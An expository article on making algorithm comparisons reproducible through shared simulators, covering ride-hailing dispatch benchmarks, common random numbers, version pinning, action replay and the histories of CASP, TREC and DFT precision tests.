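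Zhao and colleagues trained five RL dispatch methods in RideGym with two kinds of noise. The first comes from earlier work and gives randomly chosen pairings an infinite rating, which forces them into the matching. The second is their own proposal and adds a random amount to each rating, scaled to how much the ratings vary. Both fade out during training. The table shows the share of evening rush-hour requests that got a car, averaged over three runs.

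| Method | Forced pairings | Proportional noise |
|---|---|---|
| BMG-Q | 76.2% | 78.7% |
| CV-Net | 75.1% | 79.4% |
| REDA | 75.0% | 79.0% |
| Assignment-Net | 73.7% | 87.2% |
| MF-DDQN | 71.6% | 80.2% |

All five RL methods did worse than greedy dispatch, which served 78.4%, with forced pairings and better than it with proportional noise. BMG-Q went from first to last among the five, and eight of the ten pairs of methods changed order. Some of these gaps are too small to mean much after three runs, but Assignment-Net's gain of more than 13 points is large enough. Zhao and colleagues think forced pairings often send several cars to the same rider, and the matching then discards most of these choices, so the method explores too little. They say many earlier papers don't make clear which kind of noise they used.

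Even the choice of when to start measuring can affect results. Perrone, Yuan and Nicol (2003), in *Modeling and Simulation Best Practices for Wireless Ad Hoc Networks*, simulated moving devices that all start at rest, so their movement takes a while to settle into a typical pattern. Including that start-up period changed the average message delay by 5% to 30%. If two groups ran the same simulator and only one discarded this period, their delays would differ for a reason unrelated to their protocols.

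### When rankings carry over

Two methods are more likely to keep their order in another simulator when the gap between them is large. In LibSignal's four networks, there are 108 pairs of controllers in which the slower one needed at least 25% more travel time in CityFlow. The order was the same in SUMO for 95 of them (88%). For the 45 closer pairs, it was the same in only 26 (58%), which is not much better than chance. Ten of the 13 large gaps that reversed involved MAPG or IPPO. These percentages are rough because each controller appears in many pairs, so the pairs aren't independent.

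Gains like the roughly 4% that DiDi measured in its simulators would count as close results by this standard, although DiDi measured the total value of trips rather than travel time. A paper that reports such a gain in one simulator gives little reason to expect the same algorithm to win in another.

Matching the physics helps, as the two radio settings showed, but it isn't enough. The Hopper versions share a physics engine, and the ranking still reversed by a wide margin when the robot and the rules changed. A dispatch simulator has similar rules. Its developers choose what the reward counts, when a rider gives up and when the simulated day ends, and an RL method trained under one set of rules may fail under another. Hand-written methods don't train on rewards, but the reversed grid results show that their rankings can change between simulators too.

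We can't tell from these experiments how often an algorithm ranking would stay the same in a different simulator. Most of them compared only two simulators, which can agree or disagree for reasons specific to that pair. Except for the Hopper study, which used 30 seeds, the RL comparisons used five seeds or fewer or did not report a spread, so some of the reversals and some of the agreements may be noise.

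The researchers also worked to make the simulators alike. Mei and colleagues converted the same maps and traffic for both programs, and Zhu and colleagues gave both simulated users the same profiles. Companies that build private simulators for different cities don't do this, so their rankings of algorithms probably agree less often than those in these studies.

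## How a shared open environment makes results comparable

Teams in Lyon and Osaka could find out which of their dispatch rules is better by running both in one open simulator, with the same riders and scoring code. RideGym and OpenHail make this possible for ride-hailing. But even in the same simulator, two teams' scores may not be comparable if they choose different fleets, seeds, software versions or settings. A shared environment therefore needs several parts besides the simulator, each of which removes a different obstacle to comparing scores.

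### The interface between environment and algorithm

In many dispatch simulators, one program both moves the cars and decides where to send them. Anyone who wants to test a different algorithm has to take that program apart and may change the simulated city by accident.

The usual solution in RL is a standard interface, a small set of commands through which any algorithm can use any environment. It became popular with *OpenAI Gym* (2016), a toolkit that gave many test problems the same commands. Gym's maintained successor is *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024). The "reset" command puts the simulator in its starting state, and "step" carries out one action and returns a new observation and a reward. Each environment also defines what its observations look like and which actions are valid.

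RideGym follows this pattern, with one step for each simulated minute. In simplified form, a decision in the Manhattan test looks like this:

```
observation = env.reset(seed=0)    # six o'clock, cars in place

# one decision step (the hour has 60)
# observation: car 12 has 4 free seats, 2 minutes from Penn Station
#              request 3: 2 people, Penn Station to Harlem, 1 minute old
action = {car 12: [request 3]}     # the algorithm's choice
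observation, reward, done = env.step(action)
# reward for car 12: 0.54
```

During the step, RideGym applies the same rules to every algorithm. If an algorithm assigns one request to two cars, only one of them gets it. Each car then plans its route by repeatedly choosing the nearest stop it can make next, and drives for one minute. Riders who have run out of patience drop out, and new requests appear.

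The default reward gives a car 1 point for each new request, plus 0.01 per kilometre for each passenger. It subtracts 0.04 for each minute between the request and the expected drop-off. If the trip to Harlem is 7 kilometres and takes 12 minutes, the two riders will arrive 15 minutes after their request, so the reward is 1 + 0.14 − 0.60 = 0.54. The car also loses 0.08 for each minute by which the new stop delays riders it had already accepted. A team can train on a different reward and its results will still be comparable, because RideGym calculates the final scores from what happened to the riders.

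OpenHail uses the same two commands for different decisions. Its observation lists the waiting requests, the position and battery level of each car, and the queue at each charging station. An action assigns cars to requests and can send cars to another part of the city, with or without charging there. The reward is the fares minus the costs of driving and charging. Researchers can trigger a decision whenever a request arrives or a car finishes a trip or a charge, instead of once a minute, and the algorithm can ask for its next decision at a particular time.

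If Lyon and Osaka both use RideGym, their simulations no longer differ in how cars, riders and roads behave. But a score from RideGym can't be compared with one from OpenHail, because only RideGym models shared rides and only OpenHail models batteries. A standard interface doesn't make an environment open, either. Zhao and colleagues point out that Grab's DispatchGym has a Gym-style interface, but that Grab had released neither the interface nor the code more than a year after describing it.

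The interface can also be separate from the simulator. In *A GPU-Accelerated Large-Scale Simulator for Transportation System Optimization Benchmarking*, Zhang, Ao and colleagues (2024) present an open traffic simulator with its own commands. Their separate benchmark code shows how to wrap the simulator in the standard commands for five tasks, including traffic signals and congestion pricing.

A shared environment also needs a rule for how episodes end. Gymnasium separates termination, when the task is over, from truncation, when a time limit cuts the episode off. OpenAI Gym did not clearly separate the two. Towers and colleagues give the example of a car race. If the race terminates after the last lap, a driver can cross the line in a way that would lead to a crash a moment later. If a time limit truncates the race, the driver should expect to keep racing.

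RideGym returns a single signal at the end of the hour, so each team testing an RL method has to decide whether a car's final position has any value, and two teams could decide differently. OpenHail returns separate signals for termination and truncation, and treats the end of the simulated period as termination.

### Scenarios

A team in Lyon could still run RideGym with 1,000 cars and one in Osaka with 1,500, but the Manhattan test fixes the fleet, the passengers' patience, and the date and hour of the trips. Zhao and colleagues train the RL methods on trips between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m. from 6 to 12 April 2026. They set aside trips from 13 April for checking progress during training and take the published scores from 14 April.

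With this split, a method can't do well merely by memorising the riders of the test evening. A team can still look at its score for 14 April, change a setting and try again, which brings back the winner's curse. Benchmark organisers could reduce that risk by scoring methods on a later day, since New York keeps publishing new trips.

Public records list only trips that took place, so they leave out people who gave up looking for a car. Teams should also share the finished list of requests, including the details they made up, or the seed and code that produce it.

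A scenario also has to specify technical settings that look unimportant. OpenHail gives an algorithm a fixed-size list of waiting requests, because many learning methods need inputs of constant size. When more requests arrive than fit, the oldest drop out. A team that sets the list size to 50 could therefore lose riders whom a team with a list of 200 would have served, even with the same cars and demand.

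### Baselines and scores

RideGym comes with nine existing methods, so a newcomer doesn't have to rewrite them. Four are hand-written rules, and their evening results show why the code matters as well as the name:

| Rule | Requests that got a car | Average wait (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy (nearest available car, one request at a time) | 78.4% | 2.22 |
| Kuhn–Munkres (shortest total distance) | 74.1% | 1.87 |
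| Random (any car within 1 km) | 68.9% | 2.11 |
| Gale–Shapley (matches the preferences of drivers and riders) | 63.4% | 2.01 |

In this environment, random dispatch beats one of the serious methods, partly because it only considers cars within a kilometre. Zhao and colleagues say one could regard it as another kind of greedy rule. In a different simulator, a baseline called "random" might send cars from the other end of the island and make every new method look good by comparison.

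The table also shows that agreed definitions don't always identify one best method. Greedy serves more riders than Kuhn–Munkres, but its riders wait longer. The average wait covers only requests that got a car, so a rule can improve it by not serving riders who are far away. RideGym reports both measures without naming either as the main one, so Lyon could correctly claim the better waiting time and Osaka the better service rate.

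Supplied baselines do much less about unequal tuning. The other five methods in RideGym use RL, and several depend heavily on their settings, such as how many neighbouring cars a method takes into account. Zhao and colleagues say that it isn't practical for one research group to tune them all. They also changed some of the methods. For example, they left out part of CV-Net's training procedure so that all five would train in the same way, and they let every RL method leave a car empty, which the original versions didn't do. Changing the kind of noise used in training also changed how the five ranked.

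Osaka could spend a month tuning its own method and compare it with RideGym's version of CV-Net, which had been tuned much less. But because RideGym is open, unlike a private simulator, CV-Net's inventors can find better settings, run them under the same conditions and publish the higher score.

A benchmark could also limit how much training each method gets. Schettini and colleagues publish a training recipe for OpenHail's learned baseline, which trains for 500 simulated days. This took between half an hour and 21 hours, depending on fleet and city size. But such a limit would not cover the settings that a team tried and discarded beforehand. The OpenHail paper compares only how fast its baselines run, not how much they earn, so it does not yet offer scores for a new method to beat.

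### Seeds and common random numbers

Some simulated evenings are harder than others. If Lyon tests its rule on one set of evenings and Osaka uses another, the difference between their scores partly reflects luck. Running both rules on the same evenings and comparing the scores evening by evening can remove much of this luck. This technique, called common random numbers, dates to the 1950s.

It works because of a basic formula for the difference between two random quantities:

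Var(X − Y) = Var X + Var Y − 2 Cov(X, Y)

Here X and Y are the scores of the two rules on one evening. The variance, Var, is the square of the standard deviation. The covariance, Cov, measures how much the scores rise and fall together, and equals their correlation times the standard deviation of each.

Suppose each rule's score has a standard deviation of 10 points. If the rules are tested on unrelated evenings, the covariance is 0, so the difference between their scores has a variance of 100 + 100 = 200 and a standard deviation of 14.1. If they are tested on the same evenings and their scores have a correlation of 0.9, the covariance is 90. The variance of the difference is then 200 − 2 × 90 = 20, and the standard deviation is 4.5.

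Averaging over several evenings divides the variance of the difference by the number of evenings. To get the standard error of the average difference down to 1 point, the researchers would need 200 unrelated pairs of runs, but only 20 matched pairs. When both rules' results vary equally, the number of matched pairs needed is the number of unrelated pairs multiplied by one minus the correlation between the results. At a correlation of 0.5, matching only halves the number of runs.

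In *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*, Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024) report savings of more than tenfold for some disease simulations. Achieving these savings took more than reusing a seed, because in most simulators two runs with the same seed stay alike only until the first difference between them.

Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026), in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, explain why two simulator runs with the same seed can differ in ways unrelated to the change being tested. A random number generator works like a fixed list, determined by the seed, that the program reads from the top. In their example, a disease simulator uses the first number to decide whether one person gets infected. If so, it uses the second for that person's incubation time and the third to decide whether the next person gets infected. If a vaccine protects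 the first person, the simulator draws no incubation time, so it uses the second number for the next person instead of the third. The vaccine can then appear to infect or protect an unrelated person.

The same thing would happen in a taxi simulator where drivers sometimes refuse a trip. If Lyon's rule offers a trip in the first minute and Osaka's rule waits, Lyon's run uses an extra random number to decide the driver's answer. If the simulator also draws riders' destinations from the same list during the run, the two rules soon serve different riders despite the shared seed.

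One remedy is to use a separate list of random numbers for each kind of event, so that a driver's refusal can't change where riders want to go. A refusal could still change the answers of later drivers, because drivers share a list. A more thorough method calculates each number from the seed and a label for the event, such as "answer to request 812", so that the order of events no longer affects the numbers.

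Someone still has to decide which events count as the same. If request 812 goes to car 12 in one run and car 40 in the other, the two drivers could get the same random number or different ones. Buffalo and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a patient sees a different nurse, and consider both answers coherent. The choice depends on whether the randomness is tied to the appointment or to that patient and nurse.

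RideGym and OpenHail mostly avoid the problem because their cars drive at fixed speeds and their drivers never refuse a request. Once the cars are in place, chance enters only through the requests. OpenHail also draws the requests and the cars' starting state from separate lists. A more realistic version in which drivers sometimes refuse would need the more careful methods.

Testing on matched evenings also can't remove the randomness in training. An RL method trained twice with different seeds produces two different policies, just as runs of Google's chip program gave scattered timing results. Teams therefore have to train several times and report the spread.

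A shared environment also lets different laboratories match their runs by seed. If Lyon publishes its score for each seed, Osaka can run its own rule on the same seeds and subtract the scores, without Lyon's code. An overall average from Lyon would not be enough, because it doesn't show which seeds produced hard evenings.

### Software versions

A simulator can change after a team has published its scores. Gym environments therefore have a version number in their names, as in BipedalWalker-v3, where a simulated robot learns to walk. By convention, Gymnasium's developers raise the number whenever a change affects how the environment behaves. This prevents people from mistakenly comparing scores across versions, as long as the developers notice that a change affects behavior.

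Version pinning is a stricter method, in which researchers record the exact version of the simulator and of every program it depends on, then use the same versions in later runs. In *ArchSim*, Al Jannat, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested this with a simulator of graphics processors. They ran each of the 96 combinations of 12 small programs and 8 processor sizes three times with pinned versions, and report no mismatch in the 288 runs.

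Al Jannat and colleagues then switched to a copy of the simulator in which they had changed one line to double the width of a path that handles memory requests. Eight of the 96 combinations crashed. Running times changed in 66 of the other 88, by 1.08% on average and 14.66% at most, with no warning to the user. They conclude that pinning is both necessary and sufficient for reproducible simulation.

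Their data don't quite support this. In another analysis of three pinned runs per combination, running times still varied, by 1.31% on average for processors with 16 computing units. The simulator handles events in parallel for these processors, so their order can change from run to run. That variation is about as large as the average drift from the altered line, and the paper doesn't explain how it fits with a result of no mismatches. The crashes and the largest drifts are harder to dismiss. But the researchers chose the alteration themselves, so the test shows that a tiny change can matter, but not how often real updates do.

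For the Manhattan test, pinning would have to include the street map. RideGym builds its road network from OpenStreetMap, a public map that volunteers edit constantly, so two teams that build the network a year apart may simulate slightly different streets. They can avoid this by sharing one finished network file.

Pinning also preserves mistakes. If everyone had pinned the version of Plasmode with the sorting error, they would all have reproduced the same wrong results. When somebody finds such an error, the maintainers have to release a new version and score the old methods again.

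### Identifiers for a whole set-up

A fair comparison depends on a fleet size, a date, a map, a list of requests, a set of seeds, several software versions and the definitions of the scores. Few papers will list all of these correctly. *SIMEVAL-IR* (Zerhoudi, 2026) deals with a similar problem by giving complete set-ups short names that papers can cite.

SIMEVAL-IR tests programs that imitate people using a search engine. One of its set-ups is B2-AOL-IA-v1. "B2" is a test of whether a simulated user ranks search systems in the same order as a trusted set of relevance judgements, "AOL-IA" is a log of real AOL searches, and "v1" is the version. Researchers who cite this name commit to choices that they usually specify only in their scripts, such as how long a user must be inactive before the next search counts as a new session.

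Each run saves the seeds, the data version and a hash of the settings, which is a short code calculated from their content that changes if any setting changes. The toolkit also records what it discards. For instance, when it converts the AOL log, it drops 14,311 records that contain a single search. Zerhoudi says papers rarely report this number, although it affects how realistic a simulated user looks.

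A name like "Manhattan-evening-v1" could do the same for taxis. The Osaka team would not have to guess the Lyon team's settings, and the hash would show whether either team had changed them. But the settings could still be unsuitable. If the named set-up left out congestion, so would every study that used it.

### Replaying the actions

Even with all of this in place, readers have to trust that a published score is the one the simulator produced. Retraining the method to check may take too much computing power, and small differences between machines can prevent an exact match. Müller-Brockhausen, Plaat and Preuss, in *Reliable validation of Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks*, suggest publishing the actions so that readers can check the score without retraining. If the environment always responds the same way to the same action, its starting settings and a list of actions are enough to recreate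 the whole run.

For a million steps of the Atari game Pong, a full record of images, actions and rewards takes up 94 gigabytes, while the list of actions alone takes up 8 megabytes. Replaying the actions took about 6% of the training time, and between under 1% and 22% across the 11 environments tested. Replay failed in one of them. For the walking robot, 5 of 100 replays came out differently because of rounding errors.

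For the Manhattan test, Lyon would publish which requests it assigned to which cars in each of the 60 minutes. Anyone could then replay the evening and calculate a measure that Lyon had left out, such as the completion rate. Lyon could publish these assignments without revealing its dispatch rule.

The weakness is that a list of actions doesn't show who or what chose them. Müller-Brockhausen and colleagues admit that someone could write the actions by hand. This is a serious problem in dispatching because the requests in a public scenario are known in advance. A team could use the full list of requests to work out good assignments, then present them as the decisions of a rule that used no information about future requests. Some game competitions prevent this by having the organisers run the submitted program.

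### Publishing the raw results

RL researchers usually present their results as learning curves, which show how a method's score changes during training, and often don't publish the data behind them. In *Open RL Benchmark*, Huang, Gallouédec and colleagues (2024) examined the curves in a selection of influential papers and found no common way of plotting them. The shaded band around a curve could be the standard deviation, half of it, the full range of the runs or a confidence interval, and some papers didn't say which. Several smoothed their curves without explaining how. Two teams can therefore plot identical runs differently, and readers can't undo the smoothing without the original scores.

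Open RL Benchmark is a public archive of the data behind such curves. When the paper appeared, it held nearly 25,000 training runs, mostly on games and simulated robots, which had taken 72,000 hours in total. Each run comes with its settings, the exact versions of the software it used, and the command that started it, including the seed.

Researchers can use the archive instead of retraining old methods. Huang and colleagues, for example, tested whether a particular way of estimating future rewards matters in PPO, a popular RL method. They took existing PPO runs from the archive, recovered the code and command behind them, and changed only that estimate. They only had to run the changed version, three times on each of 15 tasks. It did worse on Atari games and about as well on the other tasks. Using archived baselines also avoids one form of unequal tuning, because the people who produced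 them wanted them to work.

The archive has practical problems. Libraries use different names for the same measurement and evaluate methods differently, and the archive doesn't track changes to its runs the way developers track changes to code. It also can't show experiments that nobody uploaded, so readers can see a method's full final settings but can't see a search as lopsided as the one for the SMOTE variant unless the inventors also upload their failed attempts.

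## What shared tests achieved in other fields

RideGym and OpenHail both appeared in 2026, so it is too early to see how shared tests affect ride-hailing research. Some other fields have used shared tests for more than thirty years. Their history shows fairly clearly what researchers could measure once everyone used the same test, but it is weaker evidence of how much of the later progress the test caused.

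### Protein structures

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and most proteins need the right shape to function. The sequence of the chain is easy to read, but measuring the shape in a laboratory is slow and sometimes fails, so researchers have tried for half a century to compute the shape from the sequence.

In the early 1990s, many researchers thought they were close to being able to predict protein structures. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021), in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*, recall that their methods did much worse in real use than in papers. Some of the successes may have been "postdiction", because the researchers already knew the structures. Even careful researchers who test on published structures risk biasing their predictions towards the known result, according to *Assessment of Pharmaceutical Protein–Ligand Pose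 and Affinity Predictions in CASP16*. Peer review did not solve the problem. Moult, Fidelis and colleagues (2007), in *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction*, write that misleading claims were published much more often than in most other disciplines.

In 1994, a group led by John Moult of the University of Maryland started CASP, a blind test of protein structure prediction held every two years since. The organisers ask laboratories for proteins whose structures are not yet public and release only the sequences. Teams submit predictions before a deadline, which in 2006 was usually three weeks for people and 48 hours for automatic servers. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the measured structures without knowing who made them. Assessors can't compete in the category they judge. Information about the structures sometimes gets out early, and in 2006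 the organisers dropped four proteins for this reason.

Teams can't adjust a method to fit an answer they haven't seen, whereas RideGym's test evening is public.

CASP's main score is called GDT-TS. A program lays the predicted chain over the real one and counts the share of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). The score is the average of the four shares. If 40% are within 1 ångström, 60% within 2, 80% within 4 and all of them within 8, the score is 70. Lupas and colleagues give a rough guide to the scale:

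| Score | Quality of the predicted structure |
|---|---|
| About 20 | Largely random |
| About 50 | Overall shape correct |
| About 70 | Overall and local shape accurate |
| Above 80 | Details increasingly correct |
| Above 95 | As accurate as a structure from experimental data |

In the first round, predictions for proteins without a known relative were essentially random. By 2006, typical models of medium-difficulty proteins scored about twice as high as in 1994, and the number of groups had grown from 35 to 253. But Lupas and colleagues report that overall progress largely stopped between the fifth round, in 2002, and the twelfth, in 2016.

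In 2018, the best scores for hard proteins rose from around 40 to over 60, as leading groups used neural networks to predict the distances between parts of the chain. DeepMind's AlphaFold did best that year, though it had the top model for only about a third of the proteins. Two years later, its successor AlphaFold2 reached a median score of 92.4. On the hardest proteins it usually scored above 80, while the next best models were below 60.

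Those scores were so high that one assessor said the team, which the assessors knew only as group 427, had either nearly solved the problem or cheated. Lupas's group tested this with a protein whose structure it had failed for almost ten years to work out from its laboratory measurements, so no one could have leaked the answer. Starting from AlphaFold2's prediction, the researchers readily solved the structure.

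Comparing results between rounds is harder than comparing teams within a round, because the proteins are different each time. *Evaluation of template‐based modeling in CASP13* notes that assessors divide large proteins into pieces for scoring, and whether they keep two parts together depends partly on whether any team predicted how those parts fit. As teams improve, the pieces may get larger and harder, which can hide some of the improvement. The assessors therefore also use a consistent measure of how difficult each protein is.

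The 2024 round of CASP drew 110 groups from 22 countries. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2026) found no significant improvement for single proteins, probably because most predictions already matched the measured structures to within experimental error. Predictions for RNA were still poor, although some researchers had claimed that deep learning had solved that problem too. According to CASP (2026), the 2024 round and a later public contest showed that deep learning methods were usually no better than classical ones for RNA, and that both fail badly when no related structure is known.

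The 2026 round focuses on such weak spots, including RNA and antibodies bound to their targets. Submissions of predictions closed in September, and the organisers scheduled the results for a conference starting on 30 November.

### Text search

Researchers shared tests for search systems long before the web. In the 1960s, Cyril Cleverdon and colleagues at Cranfield in England built a collection of 1,400 documents and 225 requests, with a record of which documents answered which request. *TREC* (Voorhees, 2007) describes two problems with this approach by 1990. Some groups used the same collections, but they made no concerted effort to use the same measures or compare their results. The largest collection in common use had about 12,000 documents, and companies that searched much larger ones doubted that the findings would carry over.

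The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) in 1992. NIST's *About TREC* names the US Department of Defense as co-sponsor. The first collection had about 750,000 documents. Each year, NIST sends out documents and a set of topics, and participants return a ranked list of documents for each topic. Human judges then decide which documents are relevant.

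Judging all 800,000 documents for 50 topics would take 40 million decisions. TREC therefore pools the top documents from each system, usually 100 per topic, and the judges read only those. With 40 systems, the pool would hold at most 4,000 documents per topic. TREC treats every document outside the pool as irrelevant. This is reasonable if the systems together find most of the relevant documents, but Voorhees warns that it may not work for arbitrarily large collections.

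Other researchers can later use the judgements to score a new system, with a free program that calculates about 85 measures. CASP's proteins, by contrast, no longer provide a blind test once their structures are public. The drawback of reusing the judgements is that later researchers know the answers and can tune their systems to them.

TREC's scores from different years are not comparable either, because the documents and topics change. Developers at Cornell University worked around this by keeping a frozen copy of the version of their search system, SMART, that they entered in each of the first eight rounds, then running every version on every collection. On each collection, the latest versions scored about twice as high as the earliest. Voorhees considers SMART representative because its results tracked those of other systems every year. A taxi benchmark could do the same by running old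 dispatch rules on each new set of trips.

Most of the doubling probably came early. *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program* (Rowe, Wood and colleagues, 2010) cites a 1997 analysis in which the SMART retrieval system improved by 20% to 25% a year on the 1992 collection. At that rate, scores double in under four years.

*Relative Significance is Insufficient*, by Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues, tabulated results published over the next decade, from 1998 to 2008. Many papers claimed significant improvements, but there was no overall gain on TREC's collections for ad hoc search, in which a system answers new questions about a fixed set of documents.

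Researchers can keep reporting accurate gains without raising the best score if they compare new methods with weak old ones. Suppose the best known system scores 0.28. One team improves a baseline from 0.20 to 0.22 and reports a 10% gain. The next year, another team does the same with a different idea. Both reports are accurate, but the best score is still 0.28. Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues (2009), in *Improvements that don't add up*, observe that shared test collections allow comparisons between groups and over time, but that researchers rarely made such comparisons and mostly reported only their own experiments.

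Researchers still made weak comparisons with the shared collections, but the collections let someone else discover the problem by putting ten years of published scores side by side.

### Crystals

Physicists and chemists predict the properties of materials with density functional theory (DFT), which simplifies the quantum equations for electrons enough that a computer can solve them. More than 15,000 papers a year use it. Many competing programs do these calculations. Programs using the same version of the theory should get the same answer for the same crystal, but each uses different numerical shortcuts. For silicon, a very well-studied material, the programs' predictions differed from one another by about as much as they differed from the measured value.

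Researchers had sometimes checked one density functional theory program against another, but nobody had done so systematically. In 2016, *Reproducibility in density functional theory calculations of solids*, by Lejaeghere, Bihlmayer and colleagues, reported a joint test in which 69 developers and expert users ran 15 programs, in 40 variants, on the same 71 single-element crystals. The test took 18,602 calculations.

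For each crystal, a program calculates how the energy changes as the crystal is squeezed or stretched. The researchers line up the lowest points of two programs' energy curves and measure the typical gap between them:

Δ = √( ∫ [E_b(V) − E_a(V)]² dV / (0.12 V₀) )

Here E_a and E_b are the energies the two programs calculate at volume V, and V₀ is the average of the volumes at which their calculated energies are lowest. The integral runs from 6% below V₀ to 6% above it, a range of 0.12 V₀, so Δ is the root-mean-square difference between the two energy curves. When Δ is small, the programs also agree on quantities derived from the curves, such as the crystal's normal volume and stiffness.

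No program's results could be treated as the correct answer, so the researchers compared the programs in pairs. The differences between recent programs were similar to those between high-precision experiments. Older methods agreed less well. Lejaeghere and colleagues say that programs did not agree this closely five to ten years earlier. Anyone who writes a new program can now test it on the 71 crystals to see whether it is equally precise.

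The test measured precision, meaning how closely the programs' solutions to the same equations matched. It could not show whether those equations describe real crystals correctly, and it could not detect an error that all the programs shared.

A single-element crystal is also an easy case. In *How to verify the precision of density-functional-theory implementations*, Bosoni, Beal and colleagues (2023) call the 2016 project only a first step. They cover 96 elements, each in four pure crystals and six compounds with oxygen, for 960 crystals in total. Most of these crystals would be unstable in nature, which doesn't matter for checking whether programs agree. The researchers computed reference results with two highly precise programs, then used those results to check nine faster approaches and improve some of them. Automated scripts chose the settings and ran the calculations, so others can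 repeat them.

One of the nine programs was VASP, a commercial program, and an employee of the company behind it took part. Outsiders can therefore check a program against shared problems even if its source code is not public.

This kind of agreement is harder to reach for taxi simulators. DFT programs that use the same version of the theory solve the same equations, whereas two taxi simulators may make different assumptions about how long riders wait or whether traffic slows down. Their developers would first have to agree on one set of assumptions. The wireless researchers who matched two radio settings in NS-2 and GloMoSim did this on a small scale, and the two simulators then gave nearly the same results.

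### Games and simulated robots

RL researchers have long used games as tests, but many of the tests were small or specific to one group's interests. *A survey of benchmarking frameworks for reinforcement learning* (Stapelberg and Malan, 2020) lists the Arcade Learning Environment and OpenAI Gym among the most important shared tests.

Marc Bellemare and colleagues published the Arcade Learning Environment in 2013. It lets a program play dozens of games for the 1970s Atari 2600 console by reading the screen and choosing joystick moves. The scoring comes from the original games, not from a researcher with a method to promote. The team tuned its methods on five games and tested them on 50 others.

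With so many games, researchers could test whether one method worked on tasks it was not designed for. In 2015, a DeepMind team reported that its method DQN, using the same settings for every game, beat the best earlier RL methods on 43 of 49 games. By 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 scored above a human reference player on all 57 games in the usual set. But groups have not always followed the same rules for these games, so even here published scores may not be comparable.

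OpenAI Gym also included the Atari games, but its best-known robot tasks ran on MuJoCo, which then needed a paid licence. In 2017, OpenAI released Roboschool, which offered free alternatives to eight of these tasks. OpenAI retuned them to make the robots move more realistically, so scores in Roboschool could not be compared with scores on the original tasks.

MuJoCo tasks were a standard test for years while the simulator required a paid licence, before DeepMind made it free. A test can therefore be shared without being open, as long as enough groups can afford to run it.

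### Traffic signals

Before 2021, researchers who proposed RL controllers for traffic lights mostly tested them on roads they chose themselves, often tidy grids with identical crossings. *Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks for Traffic Signal Control* (2021), by James Ault and Guni Sharon of Texas A&M University, introduced the RESCO benchmark, which runs in the open simulator SUMO. RESCO includes road networks from existing models of two German cities, Cologne and Ingolstadt. These networks range from one crossing to a district, and their crossings are irregular. RESCO also includes code for several published controllers.

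Ault and Sharon ran the published controllers on the shared networks and found that earlier methods performed poorly under changes in crossing layout and in what the road sensors could detect. With realistic layouts and better sensors, IDQN, a simple method in which each crossing learns separately, often did best. It beat several more elaborate methods that their inventors had presented as state of the art.

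RL control itself held up better than the published ranking of RL methods. RESCO's ranking is not final either, because it comes from one simulator. When the LibSignal researchers later ran controllers on Cologne roads in both SUMO and CityFlow, the controllers ranked differently in the two simulators.

### Competitions with hidden scenarios

To stop teams from tuning their methods to the test, some competitions keep the scenarios secret and have the organisers run each entry.

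The French grid operator RTE has run a competition series called Learning to Run a Power Network since 2019. Entrants train a program in an open simulator of an electricity grid, where it can switch connections and adjust power plants to keep lines from overloading. The organisers then run the submitted program on periods of demand and supply that it was not trained on. The edition held with the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2020 drew more than 300 participants, and one part of it added a simulated opponent that disconnected power lines. A team from the South Korean university KAIST won another 2020 round and reported that its program avoided blackouts in every test scenario.

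The organisers could measure how well a program handles unfamiliar days on a simulated grid. They could also rank entries from companies and universities without seeing how the entrants trained them. The tests could not show whether a program would keep a real grid running.

Some robotics competitions use real machines as well as simulation. *Integrated Benchmarking and Design for Reproducible and Accessible Evaluation of Robotic Agents* (Tani, Daniele and colleagues, 2020) describes a system for testing small robot cars that drive around a model town. Developers send their program to a server, which can run it in simulation or pass it to a remote laboratory with physical cars and the same roads. The server can hide some of the results from developers so they can't tune their programs to them. Tani and colleagues found little variation between cars or between laboratories. The paper reports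 on the system, not on the winners of any contest.

Full-size driving has many open simulators, so the organiser of a shared test has to pick one before anyone can compare scores. *Choose Your Simulator Wisely* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) lists 19 simulators for testing driving decisions, 17 of them from 2016 or later. More than half of the self-driving methods published in 2022 and 2023 had been trained or tested in simulation.

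### Whether the progress would have come anyway

Moult and colleagues, who organise CASP, admit that it is hard to know how much of the progress since 1994 would have happened without it. Several other things changed over the same period. Lupas and colleagues credit decades of laboratory work and many billions of dollars of public money with producing the data that AlphaFold2 learned from. AlphaFold2 also used techniques from language processing and came from one of the best-funded AI laboratories in the world.

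The growth in data also explains some of the earlier gains. According to *AlphaFold developers Demis Hassabis and John Jumper share the 2023 Albert Lasker Basic Medical Research Award*, CASP results had largely levelled off by 2014 when corrected for the larger database of known structures.

CASP also ran in much the same way during the slow years from 2002 to 2016 and the jump in 2020. A regular blind test was therefore not enough to produce fast progress. It may still have helped, for example by showing newcomers such as DeepMind what remained unsolved and letting them prove they had solved it.

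TREC is the only one of these tests whose effect researchers tried to measure. Rowe and colleagues surveyed people who work on search. On average, respondents thought that web users needed about half as much time to find what they wanted in 2009 as in 1999, and they credited TREC with 32% of the improvement. Rowe and colleagues also estimated that every dollar spent on TREC brought researchers $3.35 to $5.07 in benefits.

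These figures are guesses by people with a stake in TREC. NIST paid for the study, and nearly all of the 93 American respondents had used TREC's collections. Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, praised TREC for reviving research on search. But he said in the same study that it had mattered less for web search from the early 2000s on, because its collections did not keep up with those of the search companies. Most of the decade in which respondents credited TREC with a third of the gains falls in that later period.

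The programs for crystals had already improved by the time of the large comparison in 2016, so that comparison can't have caused the agreement it found, though earlier and smaller tests may have contributed. The 2023 project is better evidence that shared tests have an effect, because its researchers found flaws in some of the faster approaches and corrected them with the shared reference data.

This evidence is also subject to selection bias, since people write histories of CASP and TREC because the fields did well. Shared tests that nobody used, or that ran for years in a field that made little progress, leave fewer records. A fair estimate of what a new benchmark will achieve would have to include those tests too.

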